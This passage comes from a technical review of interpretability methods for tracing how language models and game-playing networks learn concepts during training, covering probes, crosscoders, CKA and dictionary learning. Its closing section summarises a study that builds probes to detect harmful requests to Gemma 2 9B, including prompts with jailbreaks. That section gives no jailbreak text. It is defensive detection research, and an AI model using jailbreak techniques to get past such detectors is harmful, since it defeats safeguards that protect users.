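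The gap between probe and readout also isn't universal. For "herself" and "himself", the probe and the model's answers improved together. For simple agreement, the gap appears at only one checkpoint, because the model's answers had already improved by Pythia's next checkpoint, at step 1,000.

Some gaps lasted until the end of training. The final 6.9B model chose the larger of two numbers in 63% of prompts, while a probe identified it in almost 100%. But a probe on the untrained model scored 86%, probably because the probe had learned a value for each number from other pairs. This gap is therefore poor evidence that the model compares the numbers internally. He et al. reach the same conclusion about their number tasks.

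Native expression is also a weaker standard than giving the right answer. On relative clauses, the final 6.9B model scored the right verb above the wrong one 75% of the time, but it never ranked the right verb first among all tokens.

### Swapping readouts

A readout swap keeps the hidden states from one checkpoint and scores them with the readout from another. For checkpoints *t* and *s*, the margin between the two answers is

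m = h*ᵗ* · (w*ˢ*(right answer) − w*ˢ*(wrong answer))

If a readout from later in training gives better answers from the same hidden states, those states already contained usable information that the earlier readout missed. In the two-dimensional example, replacing the earlier readout with the later one would raise accuracy from 50% to 100%.

Pythia behaved differently at step 512. No intermediate readout got simple agreement right more often than chance, so a better readout from later in training would not have been enough unless the hidden states also changed. I think the step-512 results are good evidence that information can be present before the model answers correctly, but they don't show that the readout alone caused the delay.

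Swaps did help with general next-token prediction in tests by He and colleagues, who ran Pythia 1B on Wikipedia text in nine languages. The readout from step 1,000 lowered prediction loss by 1.50 nats for hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats for those from step 512. From step 1,000 onwards, loss in each language was lowest with the model's own readout or the next checkpoint's.

Most of that improvement came from languages that are rare in Pythia's training text. English made up only 2.3% of the test tokens. For English at step 256, the best swap used the step-512 readout and lowered the loss by 0.05 nats, while the step-1,000 readout raised it by 0.73 nats. The best swap for Thai lowered the loss by 2.54 nats. The aggregate result is therefore weak evidence of how far the readout lags on English text.

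The final readout seemed to help with English agreement. When He and colleagues applied it to hidden states from step 1,000 of Pythia 1B, accuracy on the simple test rose from 80% to 92.5%. They then used orthogonal Procrustes alignment to rotate the whole final readout as close as possible to the step-1,000 readout. Accuracy fell to 56.6%, so the improvement depended on the final readout's coordinates. Alignment did not change which readout best predicted the next token from early hidden states. Using the same final readout at every checkpoint therefore does not make the logit lens a neutral standard.

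### A crosscoder fitted to the readout's weights

He and colleagues developed *parameter-trajectory crosscoding* to find out when the readout changes. It works like a crosscoder on hidden states, except that each input is one token's readout row at all 32 checkpoints. A feature represents a group of tokens whose rows share a direction, and its decoder norm measures how strongly the feature moves their scores. The method needs only the weights and covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens a text sample might miss.

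He et al. first remove the readout's overall growth by centring each checkpoint's rows on their average and rescaling them. For Pythia 1B, the crosscoder has 24,576 features, uses about 517 of them for each row, and accounts for 86% of the variation. That fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the crosscoder has nearly as many weights (3.2 billion) as there are numbers in the rows it rebuilds (3.3 billion), and He et al. measured the fit on the same rows they used for training. The crosscoder also rebuilt rows from checkpoints left out of its training, but all of those checkpoints came from step 10,000 or later.

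One score for change during training multiplies six crosscoder-based measures, including changes in decoder norms, rotation of decoder directions and turnover among the strongest features, so it is high only when they rise together. As a control, each measure was shifted in time independently and the score was recalculated 200 times. In Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B, the score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600, with p-values of 0.005, 0.005 and 0.04. Twenty of 21 Pythia crosscoders with different settings or seeds gave the same window. In measures that don't use a crosscoder, the largest movement came slightly earlier, between steps 128 and 512.

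This is also about when Ge and colleagues found new features forming in Pythia's hidden states. In OLMo 2 7B, the score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, which is 1–3% of the way through the main training stage, compared with 0.4–1.1% in Pythia. But the p-value was 0.12, so the OLMo result doesn't confirm that readouts generally reorganise in one early burst.

Results on how individual types of feature develop are much less reliable. In Pythia 160M, the share of features that persisted through training ranged from under 1% to 83%, depending on the crosscoder's size and sparsity penalty. In Pythia 1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed, but when He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did.

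### What the rows had learned

The crosscoder shows when the readout changed but not what the readout learned, so He and colleagues also trained probes on the rows themselves. The labels were 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the dictionary database WordNet. In Pythia 160M, median accuracy rose from 50% at step 0 to 87% at the end of training. All 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000, and 33 improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. By step 512, the probes for 33 categories also outperformed control probes trained on random groups of tokens with similar frequency, length and other superficial properties.

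Some of this accuracy came from recognising variants of one word, such as "dog" and "Dog". When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word in the same set, either training or test, final accuracy fell to 84% and one category never became decodable, but the early timing stayed the same. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, found similar timing by comparing distances between token vectors with measures of meaning and grammar. Both the input vectors and the readout rows of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B came to reflect meaning and grammar early. Frequent words and function words such as "the" settled first.

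### Eight features for agreement

He and colleagues then used the crosscoder to find which parts of the readout separate "are" from "is". Because each row is approximately a sum of features, they could split the score difference into contributions:

contribution of feature *i* = (activation for the right verb − activation for the wrong verb) × (h · d*ᵢ*)

The *Sparse Readout Prism* method splits scores in the same way, but for a single finished readout. In one example, a model prefers "bug" to "insect" in a sentence about programming, and the method attributes this preference mainly to features for software defects.

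For agreement, He and colleagues used hidden states from step 1,000 of Pythia 1B and the crosscoder's reconstruction of the final readout. They chose the eight features with the largest average contribution on half the prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing these features lowered accuracy from 90% to 49%, while keeping only them gave 94%. When they removed eight similar random features instead, accuracy was 93%.

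This test uses the final readout, whose advantage disappeared after alignment. In a second test, which avoids that problem, He and colleagues removed the eight directions from the hidden states and scored the result with the model's own step-1,000 readout. Accuracy fell from 78% to 50%, although the directions made up at most 1% of the hidden states' length, so the model was already using them at step 1,000. The features may still be specific to this pair of verbs, since both halves of the prompts had the same two answers. A few features also weren't enough for every task. In the task of working out who received an object, the positive contributions were spread over 4,387 features.

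Probes on hidden states showed that subject number was available before the model's output reflected it, which a crosscoder fitted only to readout weights could not have shown. The crosscoder found when the readout reorganised and which directions separated the verbs, without anyone labelling them in advance. The WordNet probes showed that the rows had begun to reflect word meaning. The agreement gap closed at about the same time as the readout reorganised, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

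### Changing only the readout's learning rate

He and colleagues tested for a causal link by training models with 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Three runs had the same starting weights and data order, but the readout's learning rate was a quarter of the normal rate in the first, normal in the second, and four times normal in the third. The median feature in the readout peaked at step 128, 64 and 32 respectively.

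A faster readout also narrowed the gap between the information available inside the model and what its output expressed. A probe predicted which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, and He and colleagues compared its prediction with the class of the model's top choice. At steps 256 and 512, the gap was largest in the slow run and smallest in the fast one. It closed by step 1,024 in the normal and fast runs, and by step 2,048 in the slow run.

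In the slow run, the readout from step 512 also lowered the loss of hidden states from step 256 by 0.91 nats, and this improvement remained after alignment. In the fast run, every checkpoint did best with its own readout. This contrast is the clearest evidence that a slow readout can hold back a model's predictions. At step 128, the fast run's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's, but by the end all the runs were within 0.06 nats of each other.

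The experiment is small, with one training run per condition. The readout contains about 42% of the weights in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia 1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. Changing that rate also changes the hidden states, because the readout and the layers that produce them train together. Frequency classes are a much cruder test than subject–verb agreement, so the runs don't show that a faster readout would have closed Pythia's gap at step 512.

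### Which dates are affected

The lag matters most when dating changes early in training. Bayazit and colleagues measured a rise in Pythia's agreement accuracy that spans the whole reorganisation window. The indirect effects they measured also depend on the readout. At step 500, a feature could encode subject number but not affect the choice of verb if the readout didn't yet use that feature's direction.

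Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes found the right task in most of the prompts that a finished Pythia model answered wrongly. The readout had reorganised long before then, so this gap needs another explanation. Körner and colleagues first observed translations at 11 billion tokens, while Pythia's window ended at about 3.4 billion, but the models and languages differ too much for token counts to settle the question. Körner and colleagues have released their checkpoints, so researchers could probe them for the translated word and swap in later readouts to see whether the model had the information before its output showed it.

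## Other ways of finding structure without labels

Autoencoders and crosscoders take a lot of compute to train, and their features depend on the dictionary size and the random seed. Several other methods also work without labels and need less compute. Some find parts of a representation, such as directions, groups of tokens or single neurons. Others only measure how much the network has changed between checkpoints, or identify which examples it has begun to predict better.

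### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which hidden states vary most, called the first component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all earlier ones. PCA has no random starting point, so it avoids the differences between runs that autoencoders can show.

However, PCA can't undo superposition. Suppose the three features of the triangle are active equally often, one at a time and at strength 1. The hidden states then have the same variance, 0.5, in every direction, so PCA can't identify the directions of A, B and C. It can also return only two components in two dimensions, which is too few for the three features.

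Researchers can still learn something from how the variance is spread. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in use:

effective rank = exp(−Σ*ᵢ* p*ᵢ* ln p*ᵢ*)

Here p*ᵢ* is component *i*'s share of the variance. Two components with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4.

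In Pythia and OLMo 2, the effective rank of the last layer fell sharply while the learning rate was still increasing, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again. The prediction loss declined almost steadily throughout. Ge and colleagues' measure of the space occupied by crosscoder features also fell early in Pythia's training and then rose.

During the expansion, Pythia's predictions increasingly agreed with those of a model that looks up the longest matching string in the training text. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came during the later contraction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these links are correlations. They also reproduced all three phases in a small linear model, but the contraction disappeared when all classes were equally common or the hidden state had as many dimensions as there were classes.

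In a separate test, Li and colleagues kept only the ten largest components of Pythia 1B's hidden states. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions, fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, about what guessing would give. A large drop was expected, because this discarded more than 99% of the dimensions. But when they removed those ten components and kept the rest, accuracy was 84.9%. The directions with the most variance hardly mattered for this task, so a plot of the first two or three components over training could miss most of what the model uses.

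### Factors and clusters

Non-negative matrix factorisation rebuilds activations as weighted sums of a few patterns, with no negative numbers in the patterns or their weights. Suppose three inputs activate three neurons as (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The patterns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are enough to rebuild all three, because the third is the sum of the first two. Both patterns include the middle neuron, so they aren't perpendicular, whereas principal components have to be.

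Non-negative matrix factorisation suits activations that have passed through a ReLU, and researchers have applied it to the chess program AlphaZero. It can't be used directly on a transformer's residual stream, which contains negative numbers. The researcher also chooses the number of patterns, usually fewer than the number of neurons, so several features in superposition may end up in one pattern. Factorising each checkpoint separately brings back the problem of matching patterns between checkpoints.

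Clustering puts each hidden state into one group of similar states. To follow the groups through training, a researcher can cluster the same tokens at every checkpoint and count how many pairs of tokens stay in the same cluster. If the method groups states by distance, rotating the whole space doesn't change the clusters. However, a token usually has several attributes and can belong to only one cluster. "Maisons", for example, is a noun, plural and French. If the clusters change, it may be only because one of these attributes has become more prominent than another.

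### Single neurons

Network Dissection, an early method for image networks, looks for neurons that match visual concepts. It uses labels only to name what a neuron responds to. People outline objects, parts and textures in a set of images, and the method then marks the region of each image where a neuron is strongly active. The neuron's score for a concept is the area where this region overlaps the concept's outline, divided by the total area the two cover. If the neuron's region covers 40 pixels, a lamp covers 50, and they share 30, the score is 30/60, or 0.5.

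Repeating this at each checkpoint gives a curve of how many neurons match some concept. With superposition, however, a neuron may respond to several concepts, and recording only its best match leaves out the others. The curve would also fall if a concept moved from one neuron to a direction spread over many neurons.

Language models seem to fall between these extremes. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coordinates of the residual stream are more meaningful than arbitrary directions. They matched each coordinate of one model to the best-correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 across pairs of models, and 0.25 after they randomly rotated one model's hidden states. The difference was small but positive for every pair. The best rotation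 they could find did far better than the original coordinates.

They also followed this difference through 29 Pythia checkpoints, comparing runs with different seeds at five model sizes. The difference averaged 0.003 at step 0, which is not clearly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end, with most of the increase after step 30,000. Part of the increase may come from the two runs becoming more similar overall, since the difference between two correlations can grow when both grow. Either way, single coordinates carry a little more meaning late in training than early, but they are still a poor substitute for directions.

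### Comparing whole layers

Another approach is to measure how similar two checkpoints' hidden states are overall, without separating them into parts. *SVCCA* (2017) introduced one such measure and used it to compare each layer during training with the same layer at the end. It first reduces each set of hidden states to the directions that hold most of the variance. It then pairs directions from the two checkpoints so that their values on the same inputs correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations.

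In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, the preprint of their 2019 study, Saphra and Lopez (2018) applied SVCCA to language-model training. They trained a two-layer recurrent language model on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia for 50 passes. They also trained separate networks to predict the next word's part of speech, semantic category or article topic. After each pass, they compared these networks' layers with the language model's. Two language models with different seeds reached a similarity of only 0.64, so that was the realistic maximum for these comparisons.

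In the recurrent layers, the model was most similar to the network trained on part of speech. Its similarity to the topic network was lowest and took longest to stabilise, hence the finding that the model learned part of speech first. The model was even less similar to the topic network than to a control network trained on shuffled topics. Training these other networks required labels, but comparing a checkpoint with the final model does not.

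Saphra and Lopez also trained ordinary probes, found that accuracy hardly changed, and concluded that probes were ineffective for studying learning. That conclusion is too strong, because their first trained checkpoint came after a full pass through the text (about 160,000 updates), when part-of-speech accuracy may already have levelled off. Their probes also had a hidden layer, which made memorising easier.

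### What centred kernel alignment measures

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out a limit of measures like SVCCA. If a measure ignores every invertible linear change, it can't tell representations apart once they have as many dimensions as there are examples. They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between examples instead. Its linear version is

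CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the hidden states from the two checkpoints, with one row per example and each column's average subtracted. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose four examples have the hidden states (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) at the earlier checkpoint. The matrix XᵀX has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √68. If a later checkpoint multiplies the second coordinate by 4, YᵀY has 8 and 32 on its diagonal, and its norm is √1,088. YᵀX has 8 and 8 on its diagonal, so its squared norm is 128. CKA is then 128 / (√68 × √1,088) = 128/272, or about 0.47. The table covers three other changes.

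| Change at the later checkpoint | CKA |
|---|---|
| All hidden states make a quarter turn | 1.00 |
| The second coordinate is four times as large | 0.47 |
| A third coordinate appears, with values 3, 3, −3, −3 | 0.22 |
| A third coordinate appears, with values 0.3, 0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | 0.999 |

The quarter turn leaves CKA at 1, even though the cosine similarity between each example's old and new hidden states is 0. Stretching one coordinate halves CKA, even though the hidden states encode the same distinctions as before and a linear probe could adapt by changing one weight. In the last two rows, the network has learned to separate the first two examples from the last two. A linear probe's accuracy at telling these pairs apart would rise from 50% to 100% in both rows, but CKA falls sharply in one and barely changes in the other.

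Kornblith and colleagues deliberately made CKA sensitive to the relative sizes of directions. They argue that size matters during training, and that networks with different seeds develop similar large components. But some large coordinates have little to do with the concepts researchers want to follow. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate similarity measures and respond especially to full stops and to the first position of the input. In most layers of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token because the norm of its hidden state was often orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

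*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) also derives how adding irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations. A fall in CKA shows that the similarities between examples have changed, but the change may not involve a new concept.

Even so, researchers widely use CKA to find where a network changes during training. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) calls it a standard tool for studying how training changes language models, and cites earlier work that used it to show that fine-tuning mainly changes BERT's top layers.

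### Grouping examples by how their loss falls

The prediction loss can hide change too, because it averages over all examples. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA that splits the loss by example and by direction in the space of the network's weights. For one example *x* and one direction *b*, the change in loss between neighbouring checkpoints is approximately

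(*b* · gradient of the loss on *x*) × (*b* · change in the weights)

The full method adds a correction for curvature, which the calculation below omits. Suppose a network has two weights, the gradient on one example is (−3, 1), and the weights move by (0.1, 0.2). Movement in the first direction changes the loss by −0.3, and movement in the second changes it by +0.2. The loss falls by only 0.1 because the increase from the second direction offsets part of the decrease from the first.

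Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the directions in which the loss has the highest curvature. They add up each example's changes in loss along one direction to get a curve, then cluster examples whose curves have similar shapes. People look for a skill that the examples in a cluster share only after the clusters have formed.

The first test of POLCA used a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the answer's digits by position, but did not separate digits that needed a carry from those that didn't. In the best cluster, 51% of members involved a carry, compared with the 45% expected by chance from adding two random digits. POLCA's best cluster reached 97%, and a simpler version that used individual weights as the directions reached 79%. After step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened, 35.5% of POLCA's clusters still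 showed a sudden improvement, compared with none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves.

The 97% is the highest result from many clusters, and the more clusters a method produces, the higher its best result is likely to be. But one of the first two directions gave a cluster that was 90% carries, so the finding doesn't depend on searching through all the clusters.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions examined had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster, for example, contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Kangaslahti and colleagues refined the descriptions by hand, which makes this result less certain than the arithmetic result.

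POLCA is hard to apply to public models. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the loss every 20 steps in their arithmetic experiment, but most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. The curvature calculations also take a lot of compute for large models, although the researchers think directions that take less compute to find would work nearly as well.

### How tightly the loss constrains the weights

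The local learning coefficient, from singular learning theory, summarises the loss around a checkpoint in one number. It measures how quickly the volume of nearby weight settings shrinks as the permitted increase in loss, ε, gets smaller. If the volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, the coefficient is λ.

If a network has two weights and its loss rises as w₁² + w₂², the settings that keep the loss within ε of its minimum form a circle with area πε, so the coefficient λ, which is the exponent of ε, is 1. If the loss depends only on w₁², the second weight can vary freely and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 0.5. A lower coefficient therefore means that more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

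In a large network, researchers estimate the coefficient at each checkpoint by sampling weights close to the saved ones. A rise suggests that the network's predictions now depend on its weights in a more complex way, but it doesn't show what the network has learned. Kangaslahti and colleagues cite other researchers who used a refined version to study how attention heads specialise.

*PolyPythias* tracked the weights more directly by fitting a hidden Markov model, which sorts checkpoints into a small number of states, to statistics of the weights. Most seeds passed through the states in a single sequence, but outlier runs did not. A model fitted to small networks could predict the sequence in larger ones. However, the early transitions were so consistent across seeds that they did little to explain why some runs perform better than others.

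### Choosing checkpoints for probes and dictionaries

These measures are most useful for deciding where to apply a method that needs more compute. Saphra and Lopez's SVCCA comparisons ran in hours, while their probes took days. A researcher with only enough compute to train a crosscoder on ten checkpoints could first compute CKA between all neighbouring checkpoints, then pick more of the ten from periods of rapid change. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints in a similar way, using accuracy and cosine similarity.

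Comparing cosine similarity with CKA helps to identify the kind of change. If cosine similarity falls but CKA stays near 1, the hidden states have probably rotated, and a frozen probe would need refitting. If CKA falls too, the researcher can recompute it without the first token and the few largest coordinates. If CKA then recovers, they probably caused the fall.

A network may learn a new concept while CKA stays flat, because the concept can occupy a very small part of the hidden states, as He and colleagues' eight directions for verb agreement did. Researchers should therefore examine some evenly spaced checkpoints as well as those where the similarity scores change.

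## Probes and dictionaries compared on the same concepts

A fair comparison between a probe and a dictionary needs a network that has learned a known set of concepts, and exact labels for those concepts. Board games meet both conditions because a program can compute which piece is on each square from the list of moves. However, nearly all the comparisons use a single fully trained network, so they show which concepts each method can find, but not when in training each method would first detect them.

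### Chess concepts over a million training steps

The exception is *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022). AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network passes a position through 20 layers, then outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. During play, a search procedure runs the network repeatedly. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed the network without the search, from its random starting weights to training step 1,000,000.

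They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that gives a position separate scores for features such as material (the value of the pieces), king safety and threats. They programmed 116 more, covering patterns such as forks and pins. For each concept, layer and checkpoint, they trained a sparse linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on other positions.

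Many of these concepts are numbers rather than classes, so the probes' score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the true value for a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average true value. If the true values are 0, 2 and 4 and the predictions are 1, 2 and 3, r² is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. A probe that always predicts the average has an r² of 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing also scores 0.

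Each concept's scores were plotted on a grid of layers against training steps, with two baselines: a probe on the raw board (layer 0) and probes on the untrained network (step 0). For many concepts, scores stayed low at every layer until about step 32,000. In later checkpoints, they rose quickly across the first layers and levelled off by about layer 10. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, r² was above 0.75 at layer 10 from step 64,000 onwards. A second training run gave similar results.

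The network's play changed over the same period. It adopted standard opening moves between steps 25,000 and 60,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, compared games between checkpoints before he saw the other results. He judged that the network understood material only crudely at step 16,000 but solidly at step 32,000, and that its understanding of king safety improved later. The step-32,000 version won all 100 of its games against the step-16,000 version. Kramnik's assessment didn't depend on probes, so it is good independent evidence for the timing.

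McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's evaluation of a position from Stockfish's concepts. Material had a measurable weight by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility gained measurable weights only after step 8,000, and these grew substantially from step 32,000. This suggests material had begun to affect the network's evaluation well before the burst of change the probes detected.

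The choice of positions may have affected when that burst appeared. McGrath and colleagues used the same human games at every checkpoint so that the scores would be comparable. But the network trained on its own games, which were random at first, so early checkpoints were tested on positions unlike those they had trained on. Some of the rise around step 32,000 may therefore have come from self-play beginning to resemble human play. Probing the same checkpoints on positions from random games would test this.

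### Factorising the same network

In the longer preprint of the study, McGrath and colleagues (2021) also used non-negative matrix factorisation to search for structure without labels. Each layer of AlphaZero computes 256 numbers for every square of the board. For each layer, the researchers collected these numbers from 10,000 positions and factorised them into 36 patterns. They then drew each pattern's weights on a chessboard to see where it was active.

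In the first layer, one pattern marked squares that a piece could reach by moving up to three squares in one diagonal direction. In the third, a pattern matched the number of opposing pieces that could move to each square. Another seemed to mark good moves for the player whose turn it was. The researchers found that these interpretations held for most of the random positions they inspected, but they did not test the interpretations quantitatively. Most patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

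Factorisation and probing were not scored on a common measure here, but the diagonal patterns help explain why probes for threats improved gradually over the first few layers. Each layer of AlphaZero combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to compute a bishop's long move. The patterns show this calculation partly complete.

Neither method explained much of the later layers. Probe scores there mostly stayed flat or fell, which suggests that these layers compute something outside the list of concepts. Factorisation needs no labels, so it should be most useful here, but the researchers could not interpret the patterns it produced. They also factorised only the fully trained network, so they could not date when the patterns emerged and compare that with the probes' figure of 32,000 steps.

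### Nine board features out of 180

The board game Othello allows a more direct comparison of probes and dictionaries. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. OthelloGPT is a language model with 8 layers and hidden states of 512 numbers, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input lists only the squares played, so it has to infer the current colours of the discs.

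Linear probes can read the board from OthelloGPT's hidden states. Researchers can also change the model's next move by editing this internal board, as Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) explain in *From States to Dynamics*. The model therefore uses the board state, so a dictionary meant to list what the model represents should include it.

In an early test that Cao and colleagues cite, a sparse autoencoder recovered only a small part of the board state. The researchers trained their own copy of OthelloGPT and considered three states for each square: empty, occupied by the player to move, or occupied by the opponent. Linear probes detected 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state with an AUC above 0.9. The other 12 belong to the four central squares, which are full from the start. In a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features, fitted to the same layer, only 9 features had an AUC above 0.9.

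All nine detected empty squares. This is the easiest state to detect, because outside the centre a square is empty until its name appears in the list of moves. Determining whose disc is on a square also requires tracking captures. The researchers later raised the count to 33 by using earlier layers and giving the encoder and decoder separate weights, so part of the shortfall came from how they had fitted the autoencoder. Their copy of OthelloGPT was also much weaker than the original, but another group reported very similar results with the original model.

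One possible cause is the sparsity penalty. Suppose three neighbouring squares often hold the player's discs at the same time, and the model represents them along three perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. An autoencoder with one feature per square needs three activations of 1, which gives an L1 penalty of 3λ. A single feature for the whole row needs one activation of √3, which gives a penalty of about 1.73λ. If such rows are common enough, the autoencoder achieves a lower loss by using entries for rows, even though the model represents each square separately.

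### Coverage and board reconstruction

A test that looks for one feature per square would miss the information about the board in such a dictionary. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, therefore used two scores. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on the sixth layer of OthelloGPT, and as many on the same layer of a chess model with the same design. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games, written as lists of moves, and produced a legal move 99.8% of the time.

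They wrote a program to check each board property, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 properties of this kind (64 squares times 12 types of piece), and Othello has 128. A feature counts as on when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. The first score is

coverage = average over properties of the highest F1 that any single feature achieves

The second score, board reconstruction, can combine several features to predict one property. Using 1,000 training games, Karvonen and colleagues listed, for each property, the features for which the property was present at least 95% of the time when the feature was on. In another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any feature on its list was on. They then calculated F1 for each whole board and averaged the results.

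Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions. One feature is on in 40 of them, another is on in a different 40, and neither is on in any other position. Either feature alone has perfect precision but finds only 40% of the cases, so its F1 is 0.57. A rule that combines them finds 80%, for an F1 of 0.89. Splitting a concept across features therefore lowers coverage, which counts only the best single feature, but has less effect on the combined rule's score.

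*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that chess dictionaries recovered less board information than probes did. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for board reconstruction. That gap is consistent with much of the missing information being spread over several features, but it doesn't measure splitting exactly, because coverage averages over properties and reconstruction averages over boards.

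Both scores also need a baseline. At the first layer of the chess model, where probes find little information about the board, the dictionaries reached 0.52 for reconstruction when the score included pieces on their starting squares. Features can predict these pieces correctly without tracking the moves, much as a words-only classifier can guess parts of speech. A study of training that did not control for this could report that the model had learned half the board before it could track any pieces.

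The scores favor dictionaries in another way, because Karvonen and colleagues used the labels to pick the best feature for every property and the activation threshold. Someone who had only the dictionary would still have to discover which features to combine. On the other hand, coverage compares one feature with a probe that can use all 512 coordinates, so a low score doesn't show that the dictionary has lost the information.

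### Layers mistaken for training

Du, Hong and colleagues are more favourable to autoencoders in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025). They conclude that autoencoders give more robust and better separated insights into OthelloGPT than linear probes, which mainly find features useful for classification. They compared the eight layers of a trained model, although the title and some of the text suggest a study of learning. If a feature is clear at layer 2 and absent at layer 6, that reflects the order of computation within one prediction, not the order in which the model learned its features.

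For tile colour, they fitted autoencoders with ten random seeds and picked the 50 best features from each, requiring an AUC above 0.7. They then counted how often each square appeared among these features. Corners and edges stood out in the first layer, and the centre became more prominent in layers 2 and 4. The probes' accuracy rose with depth, but their corresponding maps had no clear structure.

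The two kinds of map measure different things. The autoencoder maps count features that classify a square with an AUC above 0.7, a much easier threshold to meet than the 0.9 used in the earlier test. The probe maps count individual neurons whose weights have a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe's direction. If that direction were spread over many neurons, the map would show almost nothing, even if the probe worked well. The difference between the maps is therefore weak evidence that autoencoders describe the model better.

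Du and colleagues also looked for features that predict tile stability, meaning that no later move can flip a disc. Features that did so with an AUC above 0.8 were most common in layers 2 to 4. The results varied between seeds, and they acknowledge that the features may respond to simpler patterns at corners and edges.

Their labels make this explanation more likely. They label an occupied edge square as stable if it is next to a stable square, and their description of the rule does not mention colour. But Black can still flip a white disc next to a black corner by playing on its other side. A corner square is stable whenever it is occupied, so a feature that detected filled corners could score well without representing whether a disc can be flipped.

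### Detecting illegal moves with and without labels

Cao and colleagues compared probes and dictionaries on the rules of Othello instead of the state of the board. They used the fifth layer of the original OthelloGPT, again after training had finished. A move can break the rules by using an occupied square, by trapping no discs, or by being legal only for the other player. Linear probes trained on labelled moves accurately separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished the three kinds of violation.

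Their detector without labels measures how far the hidden state travels from one move to the next:

d*ₜ* = ‖h*ₜ* − h*ₜ*₋₁‖

Steps vary in length over a game, so the detector compares each step's length with the average for the same move number in 2,000 legal games. It then compares the four steps from a given move onwards with the four before it. Its score is high if the steps become unusually short, which tends to happen after an illegal move.

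This gave an AUC of about 0.68. It worked best for moves that trapped no discs (0.76) and worst for moves onto occupied squares (0.60). Cao and colleagues then measured the same distances between feature activations in eight types of autoencoder. Several had higher AUCs than the hidden states, and the best reached about 0.75.

Here the dictionary outperformed another method that uses no labels, but not the probes. Choosing the best of eight autoencoders by AUC also requires labelled violations, and probably exaggerates the improvement somewhat. Unlike the probes, the detector can't identify which rule a move has broken.

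### Harmful requests to a language model

There is no exact list of a language model's true concepts, so researchers usually test whether a dictionary helps with a task people care about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model. They expected autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar requests because a probe limited to a few autoencoder features seemed more likely to pick out the relevant concepts. A probe on the full hidden state might also pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

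The probes' training set had 4,046 prompts, and their test set had 3,850 from other collections. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked the model only to do something like count its words. The test set used different jailbreaks and harmless requests from the training set.

A linear probe on the hidden states reached an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Probes on about 20 features fit the training examples and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

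Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the hidden states to see whether the autoencoder had lost the relevant information. The table shows how much lower this probe's AUC was than the AUC of the probe trained on the original hidden states.

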